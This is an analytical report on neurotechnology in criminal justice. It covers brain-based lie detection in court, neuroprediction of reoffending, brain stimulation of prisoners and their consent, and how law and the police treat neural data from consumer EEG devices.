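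The magistrate judge in Semrau rejected the fMRI lie detection evidence because of the state of the science, but said that courts might admit such evidence in future if the research improved and more scientists accepted it. India's ban on forced tests is more durable because most of the reasoning behind it would apply even if the tests were perfectly accurate.

Two earlier cases involved Lawrence Farwell's Brain Fingerprinting test. In one, as the Supreme Court of India recounts, Terry Harrington was serving a sentence in Iowa for a 1978 murder conviction when Farwell reported that Harrington's brain responses showed no recognition of details of the killing. Iowa's Supreme Court granted Harrington relief in 2003 because prosecutors had withheld police reports about another suspect. The court said it did not need to consider the brain test, so the case is poor evidence that courts accept the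 method.

In Oklahoma, Jimmy Ray Slaughter offered a similar test by Farwell to challenge his death sentence for two murders. Farwell stated in an affidavit that researchers had tested his technique extensively, that it had a very low error rate and that scientists generally accepted it. In 2005 the appeals court found these claims unconvincing because no other evidence supported them, and said that Slaughter should have raised the test earlier.

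### Brain evidence that courts already accept

Courts are much more willing to accept brain evidence about injury and illness. Andrew describes its use in personal injury and medical malpractice claims, where a scan can help show how badly someone was hurt and whether the damage predates the accident. A scan is strong evidence of a bleed or missing tissue but weaker evidence of how the damage affects daily life, since two people with similar damage can have different symptoms. So lawyers usually also need psychological tests and witnesses.

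Brain scans raise a similar problem in disputes about mental capacity. A family may claim that their father had dementia when he changed his will, and a scan may show that his brain had shrunk. But the legal question is whether he understood what he was signing that day. The scan can support a doctor's opinion on this but can't replace it.

End-of-life cases can depend on whether an unresponsive patient is conscious. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues asked a woman in an apparent vegetative state to imagine playing tennis and walking through her home. Her fMRI scans showed patterns like those of healthy volunteers doing the same tasks, which suggested that she understood the instructions. Such a result could matter greatly to a judge deciding whether doctors may withdraw treatment. A negative result would mean much less, because the patient may have been asleep or unable to follow speech.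 Even a positive result doesn't show whether the patient would want to be kept alive. Canadian judges are therefore right not to treat such evidence as decisive.

In criminal cases, defence lawyers mainly use brain evidence to seek a lighter sentence. In Illinois in 2009, lawyers for Brian Dugan, who had murdered a ten-year-old girl, used fMRI scans to argue that he was a psychopath and therefore less able to control his behaviour. The jury sentenced him to death. The judge admitted this evidence a year before another court excluded Semrau's scans. The difference makes sense because American courts generally let defendants facing execution present a wide range of mitigating evidence, and Dugan's scans, unlike Semrau's, weren't offered as lie detection.

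In a 2015 study, Jennifer Chandler, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, examined Canadian criminal judgments from 2008 to 2012 that discussed brain scans, brain injury or the effects of alcohol before birth. She looked at how this evidence affected judges' views of responsibility, dangerousness and the chances of treatment. A judge may blame a man less because an injury makes him impulsive, but may also decide that he is more dangerous for the same reason, so evidence that his own lawyer introduces can lengthen his sentence.

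None of these uses requires reading a suspect's mind. According to Global Issues, Guterres's report warns about officials repurposing medical tools and data without proper safeguards. Defendants should be able to submit a scan as evidence of brain damage without letting prosecutors search it for signs of guilt.

### Independent validation before trial

The independent scientific review that Guterres recommends would improve on the usual practice in American courts, where the judge depends heavily on experts hired by the two sides and a poor defendant may have none. The Slaughter case shows why an inventor's assurances aren't enough, and the Supreme Court of India also warned that people who develop a technique have an interest in promoting it.

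However, the recommendation doesn't set a maximum error rate, so a reviewer could approve a test that wrongly identifies one innocent person in ten as having guilty knowledge. A government could also choose friendly reviewers or, as India's did with its BEOS committee, dissolve a review it dislikes. Publishing the reviewers' data and reasons would make both problems easier to spot.

The rule also concerns evidence that someone wants a court to admit, but police often use a test to find leads or persuade a suspect to confess. A suspect who pleads guilty may never get a hearing on whether the test works. Guterres separately asks for oversight and public reporting of any lawful use, which could help. Requiring validation before police use a test would be simpler.

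### Excluding unlawfully obtained neural data

The UN Convention against Torture already bars courts from using statements made as a result of torture. A prosecutor might argue that an EEG recording isn't a statement, which would reopen the debate about the distinction between testimony and physical evidence. Guterres's exclusion rule avoids that argument because it refers to neural data.

However, the Convention makes an exception for the trial of an alleged torturer. Inside BCI's summary of the new recommendation refers to "any proceedings" and mentions no such exception. If interrogators tortured a prisoner while recording his brain activity, the recording might help convict them. States that adopt the rule should let prosecutors use such recordings for that purpose.

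The summary also doesn't list a breach of the right against self-incrimination as a ground for exclusion, so the silent suspect's lawyer might have to rely on freedom of thought instead. India's approach is clearer because the court treats the result as compelled testimony and excludes it.

If a suspect's brain responses in a forced test lead police to a bloodstained jacket, excluding only the neural data would leave the most damaging evidence in the case and give police a strong incentive to run the test anyway. The Supreme Court of India said in 2025 that information discovered through an involuntary test is not admissible in itself. Other states could reasonably go further and exclude the jacket as well, unless police can show that they would have found it without the test. This could let a guilty person go free, as could any rule that excludes reliable evidence because of how police obtained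 it.

### A defendant who wants to offer a scan

The exclusion rule is unlikely to hurt a defendant who freely takes a brain test. But if police force a man to take a recognition test and he shows no sign of knowing the murder weapon, the rule, read literally, could stop him from using that result, even though it is meant to protect people like him. Lawmakers could fix this by letting the person whose rights the police violated choose to use the data.

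The validation rule is a bigger obstacle. It applies equally to the prosecution and the defence, and Frye, Harrington, Slaughter and Semrau were all defendants or prisoners who wanted to use a test in their favour. A strict rule might therefore block more evidence from the defence than from the prosecution, at least in countries where police rarely use these tests.

There is a good argument for being more lenient with the defence. The prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, whereas the defence only has to raise a doubt, and moderately reliable evidence can do that. In Rock v. Arkansas in 1987, the US Supreme Court let a defendant testify to what she had recalled with the help of hypnosis, despite doubts about the technique. But she was giving her own account in court, and the prosecution could question her about it. In United States v. Scheffer in 1998, the Court upheld a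 ban on polygraph evidence in military trials, even when the accused wanted to use it.

Leniency also makes it easier to choose only favourable results. Suppose a guilty person has a 10% chance of passing a recognition test. If he takes three tests in private and the errors are independent, the chance that he passes at least one is:

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

A defendant who shows the court only the test he passed makes the evidence look much more convincing than it should. Semrau disclosed all three of his scans, but another defendant might not. A court could require defendants to register the test in advance, let the prosecution observe it and disclose every result. There would then be a reasonable case for accepting a somewhat higher error rate in a recognition test offered by the defence than in one offered by the prosecution. fMRI lie detection would still not qualify, because nobody knows its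 error rate in real cases.

The rule should also exempt ordinary medical evidence. Nobody needs to prove again that an MRI scan can show a tumour, and an injured cyclist shouldn't have to pay for a new review before using a scan as evidence. According to Inside BCI, the review would cover safety, known limitations and similar matters "as appropriate", which lets courts accept established methods. Courts should still examine any new conclusion that a lawyer draws from a scan, such as that a tumour caused a violent attack. Andrew warns that poorer defendants could be unable to afford helpful evidence from neurotechnology, and an expensive validation process would make that worse unless the state paid for it.

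## Predicting offences, altering the brain, and consent in custody

Judges and parole boards often consider how likely a prisoner is to reoffend before they decide when to release him. Neuroprediction uses brain measurements to estimate this likelihood. The best-known study found a weak link between brain activity and later arrests, but a larger study of other offenders mostly failed to confirm it. There is even less evidence that stimulating the brain makes offenders less violent. Guterres wants states to prohibit both practices when they are compulsory or coercive, so it matters whether a prisoner can freely agree to them.

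### The 2013 rearrest study

Aharoni, Vincent and colleagues, in *Neuroprediction of future rearrest*, used fMRI to scan 96 male offenders while they did a task. Letters flashed on a screen, 84% of them an X and the rest a K. The men had to press a button as fast as possible for every X but not for a K. Because X was common, pressing became a habit, and they sometimes pressed for a K by mistake.

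The researchers compared brain activity during these mistakes with activity during correct presses. They looked at the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region that helps people notice their own errors. They theorized that someone whose brain responds weakly to a mistake may also be worse at controlling his impulses outside the laboratory.

They then followed the men for up to four years after release. Police rearrested 60% of the half with lower activity and 46% of the half with higher activity. After the researchers accounted for other risk factors, the odds of rearrest were about twice as high for men with low activity.

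That is a notable result for a letter game, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whom to release. If a parole board had released the 48 men with the highest activity and kept the other 48 in prison, police would have rearrested about 22 of the men it released, while about 19 of the men it kept would have avoided rearrest if released. Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of crime, since police miss many offenders and arrest some innocent people.

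The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack also pointed out that a formula fitted to 96 men will describe those men better than it predicts what strangers will do. In *How well can we predict future criminal acts from fMRI data?* (2013), he reanalysed the data by fitting the model to 90% of the men and testing it on the remaining 10%, repeating this until every man had been in a test group. His error score was based on the squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, so a perfect forecast would score 0.

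A forecast that gave every man the same risk had an error of 0.214. Adding the brain measurement reduced the error by about 3%, to 0.207, and adding age as well reduced it to 0.203. Poldrack confirmed that the link existed but called the gain in prediction "exceedingly small".

The best test is to try the original model on new people. Allen did this with 290 men and 248 women in *The Neuroprediction of Recidivism*, a 2021 dissertation supervised by Aharoni. Among the men, brain activity did not significantly improve predictions of rearrest within four years once the model included age and scores for psychopathic traits, whether for violent crimes, non-violent crimes or serious crimes overall.

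Among the women, brain activity did help to predict non-violent crime, but in the opposite direction. Allen, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) report in *Hemodynamic activity in the limbic system predicts reoffending in women* that women with high activity were more likely to be rearrested. A prison that applied the 2013 finding to women would have rated those less likely to be rearrested as the higher risk.

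Even this reversed result is weak. In the dissertation it barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.046), and Allen used a one-tailed test, which is normally used when the researcher has predicted the direction of the effect. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.09, which is not significant.

### Newer models and ordinary risk scores

Researchers often judge a risk model by taking one person who reoffended and one who did not, and asking how often the model gives the first a higher risk. Guessing would be right half the time. Three studies report this figure with and without brain data:

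| Study | People | Without brain data | With brain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aharoni and colleagues, 2014 follow-up | 96 men from the 2013 study | 68% | over 75% |
| Delfin and colleagues, 2019 | 44 forensic psychiatric patients | 69% | 81% |
| Allen, 2021 | 236 women new to the model | 68.1% | 69.5% |

The gain is much smaller in the only study that tested an existing model on new people.

*Prediction of recidivism in a long-term follow-up of forensic psychiatric patients* (Delfin et al., 2019) reports the most impressive result. Its machine learning model combined measurements of patients' brain blood flow at rest with clinical risk factors, such as age at first crime, and correctly classified 36 of 44 patients (82%). *Predicting criminal and violent outcomes in psychiatry*, a 2022 meta-analysis, compares this with 64% for the clinical factors alone and concludes that combining the two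 kinds of information is important.

That conclusion is too strong for such a small study. The improvement came from eight patients, and the margin of error for the 82% runs from 67% to 92%. The clinical model was also a weak baseline. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have matched its 64% accuracy, since 28 of the 44 patients did not reoffend.

*Multimodal imaging measures predict rearrest* (Steele, Claus and colleagues, 2015) added EEG to the fMRI data for 45 of the men from the 2013 study. Allen gives an accuracy of 83% for its best model, while a more recent review gives 78%. Either figure would be useful if it held up in other groups, but a study that reuses the same men can't show that it does.

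*Age of gray matters*, by Kiehl, Anderson and colleagues, used machine learning to measure how far the brain had aged, because younger people commit more crime. But a court already knows a prisoner's age, which is itself linked to rearrest. Allen cites American figures in which police rearrested 67.6% of people released at 21 or younger within eight years, compared with 13.4% of those released at 65 or older. That gap is far larger than the one between the two halves of the sample in the 2013 study.

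Some newer research examines past offences rather than predicting future ones. *Explainable Rhythm-Resolved EEG for Retrospective Comparison of Psychiatric-Service Adults* (October 2026) compares psychiatric patients who have already committed violent offences with people who are not patients. Software that separates these groups may be detecting illness or medication rather than a tendency to violence. The paper warns against expecting a single brain pattern to explain violence in everyone.

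Ordinary risk tools are moderately accurate and much cheaper than brain scans. *Neuroscience informed risk assessment in forensic mental healthcare* (Haveman, Jin and van Dongen, 2026) puts their accuracy at 65–75%. One common tool, the LSI-R, scores people on matters such as criminal history, employment and drug use. In *Predicting Offenders' Institutional Misconduct and Recidivism*, it scored a person who reoffended above one who did not 71% of the time for violent reoffending and 66% for non-violent reoffending. On one scale, prison officers' ratings of inmates' behaviour reached 78% for violent reoffending, but they were little better than guessing for other crimes. A prison could reasonably try such ratings before buying a scanner.

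### Detaining people for what they might do

Many people object that the state should detain someone for what he did, not for what a scan suggests he might do. A man does nothing wrong by having a brain that responds weakly to mistakes. He also can't disprove the forecast from prison, because he would have to be free to show that he wouldn't reoffend.

Defenders of neuroprediction reply that courts already use risk estimates. Judges consider danger to the public when they refuse bail, and parole boards do so when they delay release. These estimates also rely on things a prisoner can't change, such as age and past convictions. Allen cites research in which clinical interviews predicted rearrest little better than chance, so removing formal tools could make the estimates worse.

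This is a good reply to someone who accepts a questionnaire but thinks a brain scan is uniquely unfair. It doesn't show that detaining people for future crimes is just, or give courts a reason to add a scan that barely improves on the questionnaire.

The objection is strongest when a forecast keeps someone in prison beyond the sentence he deserves, and weaker when it helps him leave early. Allen similarly distinguishes using risk assessment for treatment or early parole from using it against the offender's interests. But these uses are hard to separate. If a parole board releases people with reassuring scans, those with worrying scans will serve longer, and a prisoner who refuses a scan may seem to be hiding something. A ban on coercive prediction would have to cover this pressure as well as physical force.

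Forcing a man to do the letter task would not work anyway, because if he never presses the button, he makes no mistakes to measure. Delfin and colleagues' method is more worrying in this respect because it measures the brain at rest, so the person has to keep still but doesn't have to perform a task.

### Stimulation to reduce aggression

Some researchers hope to lower the risk of violence by stimulating areas of the brain involved in self-control or empathy. The methods differ in strength and in how easily a person can stop them:

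- *Scalp current* (tDCS) is usually too weak to make neurons fire by itself. It makes those near one of the pads slightly more or less likely to fire, and the person can take the pads off.
- *Magnetic pulses* (TMS) can make neurons fire directly. Repeated pulses can leave an area more or less active for some time afterwards. Haveman and colleagues report that they have increased empathy in people outside the justice system, but that researchers have rarely tried them on offenders.
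- *Implants* can stimulate a deep region day and night. Removing them requires a second operation.

A prisoner who expects stimulation to make him calmer may say that it did, especially if he thinks the prison wants to hear it. To test whether stimulation works, researchers therefore need a sham group, whose members wear the same equipment but receive little or no current.

Very few such trials have involved prisoners. *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation Techniques* (2020) found only one that met its criteria. Each group had fewer than ten inmates, and the researchers stimulated both sides of the front of the brain. The inmates reported expressing less physical and verbal anger, and the effect was clearest among eight murderers. However, the researchers relied on the men's own reports and did not control for other differences between the groups.

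In 2019 Spain's interior ministry halted a later trial of electrical stimulation through the scalp on violent prisoners after press coverage raised ethical concerns. The decision may have protected some prisoners from pressure to take part, but it left researchers without a larger trial to test the early result.

*Prefrontal tDCS modulates risk-taking in male violent offenders* (2024) describes a better-designed experiment with 22 violent offenders and 24 men with no record of violence. Each man received real current in one session and sham current in another, and neither he nor the researchers knew which he was getting. He then played a game in which each pump of a virtual balloon earns more money but may burst it. Real current improved the offenders' decisions but not those of the other men. This is reasonable evidence that one session can change how offenders play the game, but the game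 did not measure aggression.

*Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) as an intervention to improve empathic abilities* (Sergiou, Woods and colleagues, 2020) describes a planned randomised trial that aimed to reduce violent behaviour in forensic offenders with alcohol or cocaine problems. Haveman and colleagues, one of whom helped plan that trial, write that recent studies of stimulation in offenders found stronger brain responses related to empathy and less aggressive behaviour, but they still call for more research.

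In trials on healthy people, whether brain stimulation appears to reduce aggression can depend on what researchers measure. *Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation for the Modulation of Aggressive Behavior*, a 2023 review, describes an experiment in which 81 healthy adults received real or sham current. The next day they read stories about a physical and a sexual assault, and those who had received real current said they would be less likely to commit either. But the groups did not differ on a task in which people can stick pins into a virtual doll that represents someone else.

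None of these results shows that stimulation prevents violence after release, which is what a parole board would need to know.

### Torture and ill-treatment

The UN Convention against Torture defines torture as severe physical or mental pain or suffering that is intentionally inflicted for a purpose such as getting a confession, punishing or intimidating someone. A public official must inflict it or at least tolerate it. Cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, often called ill-treatment, is serious abuse that falls short of this definition, for example because the pain is less severe. States may not use either, even in an emergency.

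Article 7 of the Covenant also bans torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, as well as medical or scientific experimentation without the person's free consent. As worded, the consent rule covers even painless experiments, which makes it especially relevant to electrical current applied to the scalp.

*Neurotechnologies and the Prevention of Torture* (Andrew, 2025) warns that officials could in theory adapt magnetic stimulation or implants to cause psychological suffering or force confessions without leaving physical evidence. Police might also be able to coerce a suspect by switching off his Parkinson's implant until he talked, since his tremor and stiffness could return. Doing this to extract a confession would be torture if the suffering was severe.

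A device that makes a prisoner docile without distressing him is harder to classify, for the same reason as the painless headset that worries Genser and colleagues. Guterres's recommendation helps here because, according to Inside BCI, it separately prohibits "any kind of social control or coercive behavioural conformity", so a lawyer would not have to prove that the prisoner was in pain.

The technology could also help victims. Andrew suggests that brain scans might help document the effects of torture, and that wearable devices could alert supervisors to signs of distress among detainees. The alerts would have to go to someone outside the prison, because an abusive guard could use them to identify the prisoner closest to breaking down.

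### A prisoner offered earlier release

Suppose a man has served four years of a six-year sentence for assault. The parole board offers to release him now if he accepts ten sessions of electrical stimulation through the scalp to reduce his aggression.

Supporters of the offer can say that it gives him a new choice, because he can refuse and serve the sentence the court gave him. That is true if the board would otherwise have kept him in prison. But if he had already earned parole through good behaviour, the board is threatening to withhold parole he would have received. He can't easily tell which is the case, because only the board knows what it would have decided without the offer.

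The reason for the stimulation also matters. The sessions look like treatment if a prisoner asked for help because his rages had destroyed his marriage, but like control if the prison chose him because he was difficult to manage, even though the current is the same. A practical test is whether a doctor with no connection to the prison would offer the procedure to a free person with the same problem. Magnetic stimulation for depression would pass, but scalp current for aggression would pass only as part of a trial, because the evidence for it is too weak.

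The weak evidence also undermines the exchange. If the board thinks the man is safe to release, it should release him without the current. If it thinks he is dangerous, it has no good reason to believe that ten sessions will make him safe.

Someone might object that rejecting the offer on his behalf is paternalistic, since he might gladly accept some tingling to avoid two more years in prison. This objection is serious, and it would be stronger if good trials showed that stimulation prevented violence, because refusing to consider the treatment could then keep people in prison who could safely leave. Haveman and colleagues suggest that prisoners might even have a right to effective neuromodulation as part of their rehabilitation.

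It would be better if the prison offered the treatment to anyone who might benefit and the board judged only how prisoners behave. If the treatment worked, the man's conduct would improve and the board could take that into account. It would not need to know why he had improved, and he would lose nothing by refusing.

European law doesn't clearly settle the matter. The European Convention on Human Rights allows some interference with private life to protect public safety. Haveman and colleagues explain that even forced stimulation could be lawful if it was effective, proportionate and less intrusive than the alternatives. Applying current to the scalp barely affects the body, which makes it easier to justify. But it might affect a person's emotions and empathy, and courts have said little about how the law protects these. Guterres's ban on compulsory neuromodulation has no public safety exception.

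### Whether a prisoner can consent

Guterres says consent must be free, prior, informed, explicit and revocable. It is fairly easy to check whether consent was prior and explicit. The prison needs a form that the prisoner signed before the first session and that names the procedure rather than just "treatment".

*Informed* consent is more demanding. A doctor would have to tell him that nobody knows whether the current will make him less violent. Before a brain scan for neuroprediction, he would also need to know that the result could count against him.

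*Revocable* consent is difficult whenever release depends on it. If the man develops headaches after three sessions and stopping means two more years in prison, he can withdraw only in theory. An implant would make this worse. He might ask a doctor to switch it off a year after his release, and the board would then have to decide whether to send him back. With neuroprediction, he can refuse further scans, but he can't make the board forget a score it has already seen. The UN Human Rights Council adds in its 2025 resolution that consent should be "real" and "effective", which seems to exclude a right to withdraw that exists only in theory.

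The hardest requirement to meet is that consent be *free*. The argument that prisoners can never meet it starts from the premise that people consent freely only if they can refuse without fearing serious consequences. Prison staff control a prisoner's safety, visits and daily comforts, and their reports influence his release. Even if nobody threatens him, he may reasonably fear losing something if he refuses, so on this view his agreement is never free.

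A Michigan court accepted much of this argument in 1973, in Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health. The state had held a man in psychiatric institutions for many years after accusing him of murder and rape. He agreed to a study of uncontrollable aggression in which surgeons would implant electrodes in his brain and might then destroy some of the tissue. Officials dropped the study after it became public. The court held that he could not validly consent to such dangerous, experimental surgery while he depended on the institution for his release. It also found his detention unlawful, and once he expected to go free, he withdrew his consent.

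His change of mind is strong evidence that confinement had influenced his decision. But if that argument applied to every procedure, it would also invalidate prisoners' consent to dental work and chemotherapy, and doctors would have to leave them untreated or treat them without asking. Haveman and colleagues note that offenders quite often have brain damage, so a total ban on neurotechnology in prisons could deny care to people who particularly need it.

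Refusing to accept any consent given in custody would also prevent useful research. Studies of healthy adults, such as *The Effect of Multi-Session Prefrontal Cortical Stimulation on Aggression* (Choy, Tan and Wong, 2023), which had 88 participants, can't simply replace studies of offenders. In the balloon experiment, the current improved decisions only among violent offenders, so a trial on healthy people would have missed the effect. Such a trial could also miss harms to offenders.

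The Michigan court said that detained patients could still consent to accepted forms of brain surgery, because doctors understood the risks and benefits better. That seems right. A prisoner's consent deserves more trust when the procedure is low-risk, he can stop it, and his choice does not affect his release. A small trial of electrical current applied to the scalp could meet these conditions, but an experimental implant for aggression could not.

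Researchers can considerably reduce the pressure. In the New Mexico scanning studies, Allen and colleagues paid volunteers the standard rate for prison work, so money gave them little reason to choose the scanner over another job. A trial of stimulation could go further by using doctors from outside the prison and never telling the parole board who took part. The independent lawyer Guterres demands would also help, if they could challenge a prison that punished people for refusing.

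The Secretary-General's requirement of explicit consent needs an exception for emergencies. It covers any use of neurotechnology in justice settings, but a prisoner who is unconscious after a seizure can't consent to an EEG. Doctors should be able to do the test, as they would for any other patient, as long as the police can't use the recording.

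## Brain data from consumer devices

People can now record their brain activity at home with headsets sold for sleep, meditation or games. The company that sold the headset may still have the recordings when police start an investigation. Guterres warns that such recordings could end up in court, but the UN's story on Global Issues gives no real example. Five American states have passed laws on neural data, but most of their rules apply to companies, and only Montana's clearly restrict the police.

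### What a headset records

Suppose a man wears an EEG headband every night to track his sleep, and police later suspect him of a killing that took place at two in the morning. Many consumer headbands have only about four electrodes, while a standard hospital recording uses around 20. The headband electrodes usually sit on the forehead and near the ears, where hair doesn't get in the way but eye and jaw muscles are close by.

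The software separates the signal into rhythms. Alpha waves, at about 8 to 12 cycles per second, tend to get stronger when a person relaxes with closed eyes. Slower delta waves dominate deep sleep. An app then converts the strength of these rhythms into a score for a state such as "calm" or "focus", often using a formula the company keeps secret.

Sleep tracking is the best-supported use of consumer EEG devices. Sleep laboratories define the stages of sleep partly by EEG, so researchers can have a person wear a headband and laboratory equipment on the same night and compare the results. Arnal and colleagues did this in 2020 with 25 people and a headband from Dreem, a company that employed several of the researchers. The headband's software matched the experts' consensus on the sleep stage for 83.5% of half-minute periods, compared with 86.4% for the average individual expert. At that rate,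 the software would mislabel about 80 minutes of an eight-hour night, though some of those errors would only confuse one stage of sleep with another. Such a record is good evidence of whether the wearer slept for most of the night, but weaker evidence of whether they were awake at a particular minute.

Attention and stress scores are harder to check because no laboratory recording defines either state. A person may concentrate as hard on money worries as on doing accounts. Jaw clenching also produces electrical noise in the same frequency range as the faster brain rhythms that some apps treat as a sign of mental effort, so chewing gum might raise a stress score. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026) cites a "wearable gap", in which sensors are improving faster than the standards for validating them.

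Some devices also change the brain activity they measure. NextSense's Smartbuds, which went on sale in February 2026, are earbuds that record EEG and play sounds to deepen sleep, so their recordings would partly reflect the effect of the sounds.

A gaming headset could reveal more, because the game's software can record exactly when each picture appears. In 2012 Martinovic and colleagues used a cheap Emotiv headset to record volunteers while they looked at digits, bank logos, faces and maps. The P300 response helped the researchers guess private details, such as a person's bank or the area where they lived, reducing uncertainty by roughly 15–40% compared with random guessing.

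That is a concealed information test on consumer equipment. Police would learn little about a killing from old brain recordings, because an ordinary game is unlikely to show a picture of the murder weapon. But anyone who could add pictures to the game could test players without telling them.

### What companies keep and share

The best-known evidence on what happens to these recordings is the Neurorights Foundation's review of 30 companies. In *Safeguarding Brain Data*, Genser, Damianos and Yuste (2024) searched the internet for consumer products that record neural data. They excluded medical devices, products sold only to businesses, and devices that stimulate the brain without measuring it. They collected the companies' privacy policies and user agreements, and from August 2023 wrote to each company up to three times to ask for any documents they had missed, though only 11 replied. Two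 researchers coded each document separately, and a third helped settle disagreements.

Of the 30 companies:

- 29 appeared to have access to customers' neural data with no meaningful limits.
- 13 explicitly mentioned neural data in their policies.
- 20 said they could share personal information with third parties in some circumstances, one said it could not, and nine were unclear.
- 17 said they could share customers' data to comply with legal requests.
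- 14 explicitly gave customers a right to delete data.
- Four mentioned trying to limit how much data they collected.

Genser and colleagues report that 29 companies "can and may" share data, but that figure includes the nine whose policies were unclear. They also say that more than 85% can apparently sell it, although only two companies implied that they did and 24 didn't mention the subject. It is reasonable to assume that American companies are allowed to do what neither the law nor their own policies forbid, but this doesn't show how many sell brain recordings. The review predates all the state laws on neural data, so some policies have probably changed. It comes from a group that campaigns for such laws, though Genser and colleagues say that they studied only documents and make no claims about the companies' intentions.

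Their claim that companies collect "gigabytes to terabytes" of data and need about one ten-thousandth of it to run the product looks doubtful. A headband that takes 256 two-byte readings a second from each of four electrodes produces about 7 megabytes an hour, so it would take more than 130 hours to fill a gigabyte.

Genser and colleagues' main point is that, however much data a company collects, keeping the raw recording rather than just the focus score lets it analyse the recording again for another purpose. For example, a good enough recording made to measure attention might also reveal that a customer has epilepsy. Many of the companies keep recordings indefinitely after removing names. Genser and colleagues think today's databases are probably too small for anyone to identify a customer from the brain signal alone, but they expect this to change as the databases grow.

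Brain data from these devices has already reached people in authority. An investor in the company BrainCo gave 50 headbands to a Chinese primary school, which reportedly used them to monitor pupils' concentration. The teacher and the company received the full data, but the parents did not. The school suspended the programme after a Wall Street Journal video about it drew wide attention.

### Chile's constitution and the Emotiv case

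Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to say that the law must especially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then bought an Emotiv headset and used it to record his brain activity. Emotiv stored the recordings on its servers, and he couldn't export them without paying for a better licence. He sued, arguing that the company had put his mental privacy at risk.

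Emotiv argued that the plaintiff had accepted its terms and that it removed identifying details before using data for research. A lower court rejected his claim, but Chile's Supreme Court ruled for him in August 2023. It held that a company needed a customer's specific consent, not just acceptance of its general terms, to use their brain data for research, even if it anonymized the data. The court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

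The Emotiv decision protects customers from a common practice. However, it concerned a company, and the constitutional amendment leaves the detailed rules to ordinary legislation. A Chilean suspect could argue that the constitution also protects his brain recordings from the police, but the decision doesn't establish when a judge should grant a warrant for them. The New York Times reports that Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico also have proposals to protect neural data.

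### Five state laws with different definitions

The American laws mostly add neural data to existing lists of sensitive information. The dates and definitions for the first four states come from the Neurorights Foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026), and those for Vermont from the law firm Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026). The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the nerves in the rest of the body.

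| State | In force from | Nervous system covered | Main rule for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Central and peripheral | Get consent first |
| California | January 2025 | Central and peripheral | Let customers delete data, limit its use and refuse its sale |
| Montana | October 2025 | Central and peripheral | Get consent first |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Central only | Get consent first |
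| Vermont | January 2028 | Central only | Get consent, and use data only as reasonably necessary for the original purpose |

These differences affect products such as Meta's Neural Band, a wristband that reads electrical signals from the muscles so that a person can write a message by moving a finger on a table. Colorado's and California's definitions may well cover it, but Connecticut's and Vermont's probably don't, because the band doesn't measure the brain or spinal cord. Montana's definition includes the peripheral nervous system but excludes "downstream physical effects of neural activity", such as movement, pupil dilation and breathing rate, so Meta could argue that a muscle signal is one of those effects.

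Colorado's law has another gap. It treats neural data as a type of "biological data", which it defines as data that someone uses or intends to use "for identification purposes". The maker of a meditation app could argue that it uses brain waves to measure calm, not to identify anyone, so the rule doesn't apply.

Vermont's law is stricter about reuse. A customer's consent to EEG recording for a focus app doesn't allow the company to use the data for advertising. Cooley thinks it is still unclear whether a company may train its own AI models on the data to improve the same app. The law applies to any company that handles the neural data of at least 3,000 consumers, whatever its revenue. Customers can't sue under it, and until mid-2029 the state's attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed before taking them to court.

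Vermont passed another law in 2026, H.814, which recognises rights to mental privacy and freedom of thought. Lawmakers removed its enforceable rules before adopting it, so for now it mainly requires a state council to study the subject and report by January 2027.

Other states have considered going further. Two Illinois bills would let people sue companies themselves, according to the law firm Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026). That could matter a great deal, because a state attorney general may have little time to pursue a small headset company. Delaware's legislature has also passed a bill, which was awaiting the governor's signature when Pluribus News published *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*.

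The US has no federal law specifically on neural data. The proposed MIND Act would require the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, to study the subject and would create a standard definition. The bill had made no progress by May 2026, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine did not expect it to pass in an election year. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, generally doesn't apply when a company sells a headset directly to a customer.

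The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but it has to judge them case by case, as Antonopoulos points out in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*. It can easily accuse a company of deception if the company sells brain data it promised to keep private. The accusation is harder to make when the company promised nothing, which gives companies a reason to keep their policies vague.

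### When police ask for the recording

Consumer privacy laws generally let companies comply with lawful demands from the police. Genser and colleagues compared the companies' policies with six sets of privacy rules, including California's law and the European Union's GDPR, all of which allow disclosure for law enforcement. A company could therefore follow a strict privacy law and still give the man's recordings to a detective.

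Company policies set different conditions for disclosing user data to authorities. Healium's allows disclosure under a court order or subpoena, or when the law otherwise requires it. OpenBCI's also mentions a "governmental request", which could include a letter that no judge has reviewed. None of the 30 companies promised to resist such requests. The genetic testing company 23andMe has promised to use all practical legal means to do so, and a headset company could make the same commitment.

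The US Constitution may not help the man much either. Under Supreme Court decisions from the 1970s, its protection against unreasonable searches usually does not cover records that people hand over to a company. Police can often get such records with a subpoena, which is easier to obtain than a warrant. But in Carpenter v. United States (2018), the court required a warrant for a week or more of phone location records, because they reveal so much about a person's life and phones create them automatically. The man's lawyer could argue the same about months of brain recordings. Prosecutors would reply that people need a phone to take part in modern life but do not need a sleep headband. It is hard to predict which side would win.

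Montana's *SB 163* (2025) added neural data to the state's genetic privacy law. According to Cooley's *Montana on the Brain* (2025), government bodies now need a search warrant or an investigative subpoena to obtain this data, and a court can issue either only if it finds probable cause. The law firm Perkins Coie adds that the state also needs a court's approval to see the results of a search in a company's database. This would matter if police tried to identify an unknown person by their brain signal, as they now do with DNA. Customers can waive the protection, so someone who carelessly accepts a company's terms might lose it.

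Police can sometimes get data without a judge's approval by buying it. The Montana Legislature's *SB 282* (2025) bans such purchases for many kinds of information. The digital rights group EFF calls it the first state law to do so, and lists health status, biometric data and precise location among the information that officials may no longer buy. EFF's list doesn't name neural data, but SB 163 should cover it, since police who bought a brain recording would be obtaining it without a court's approval.

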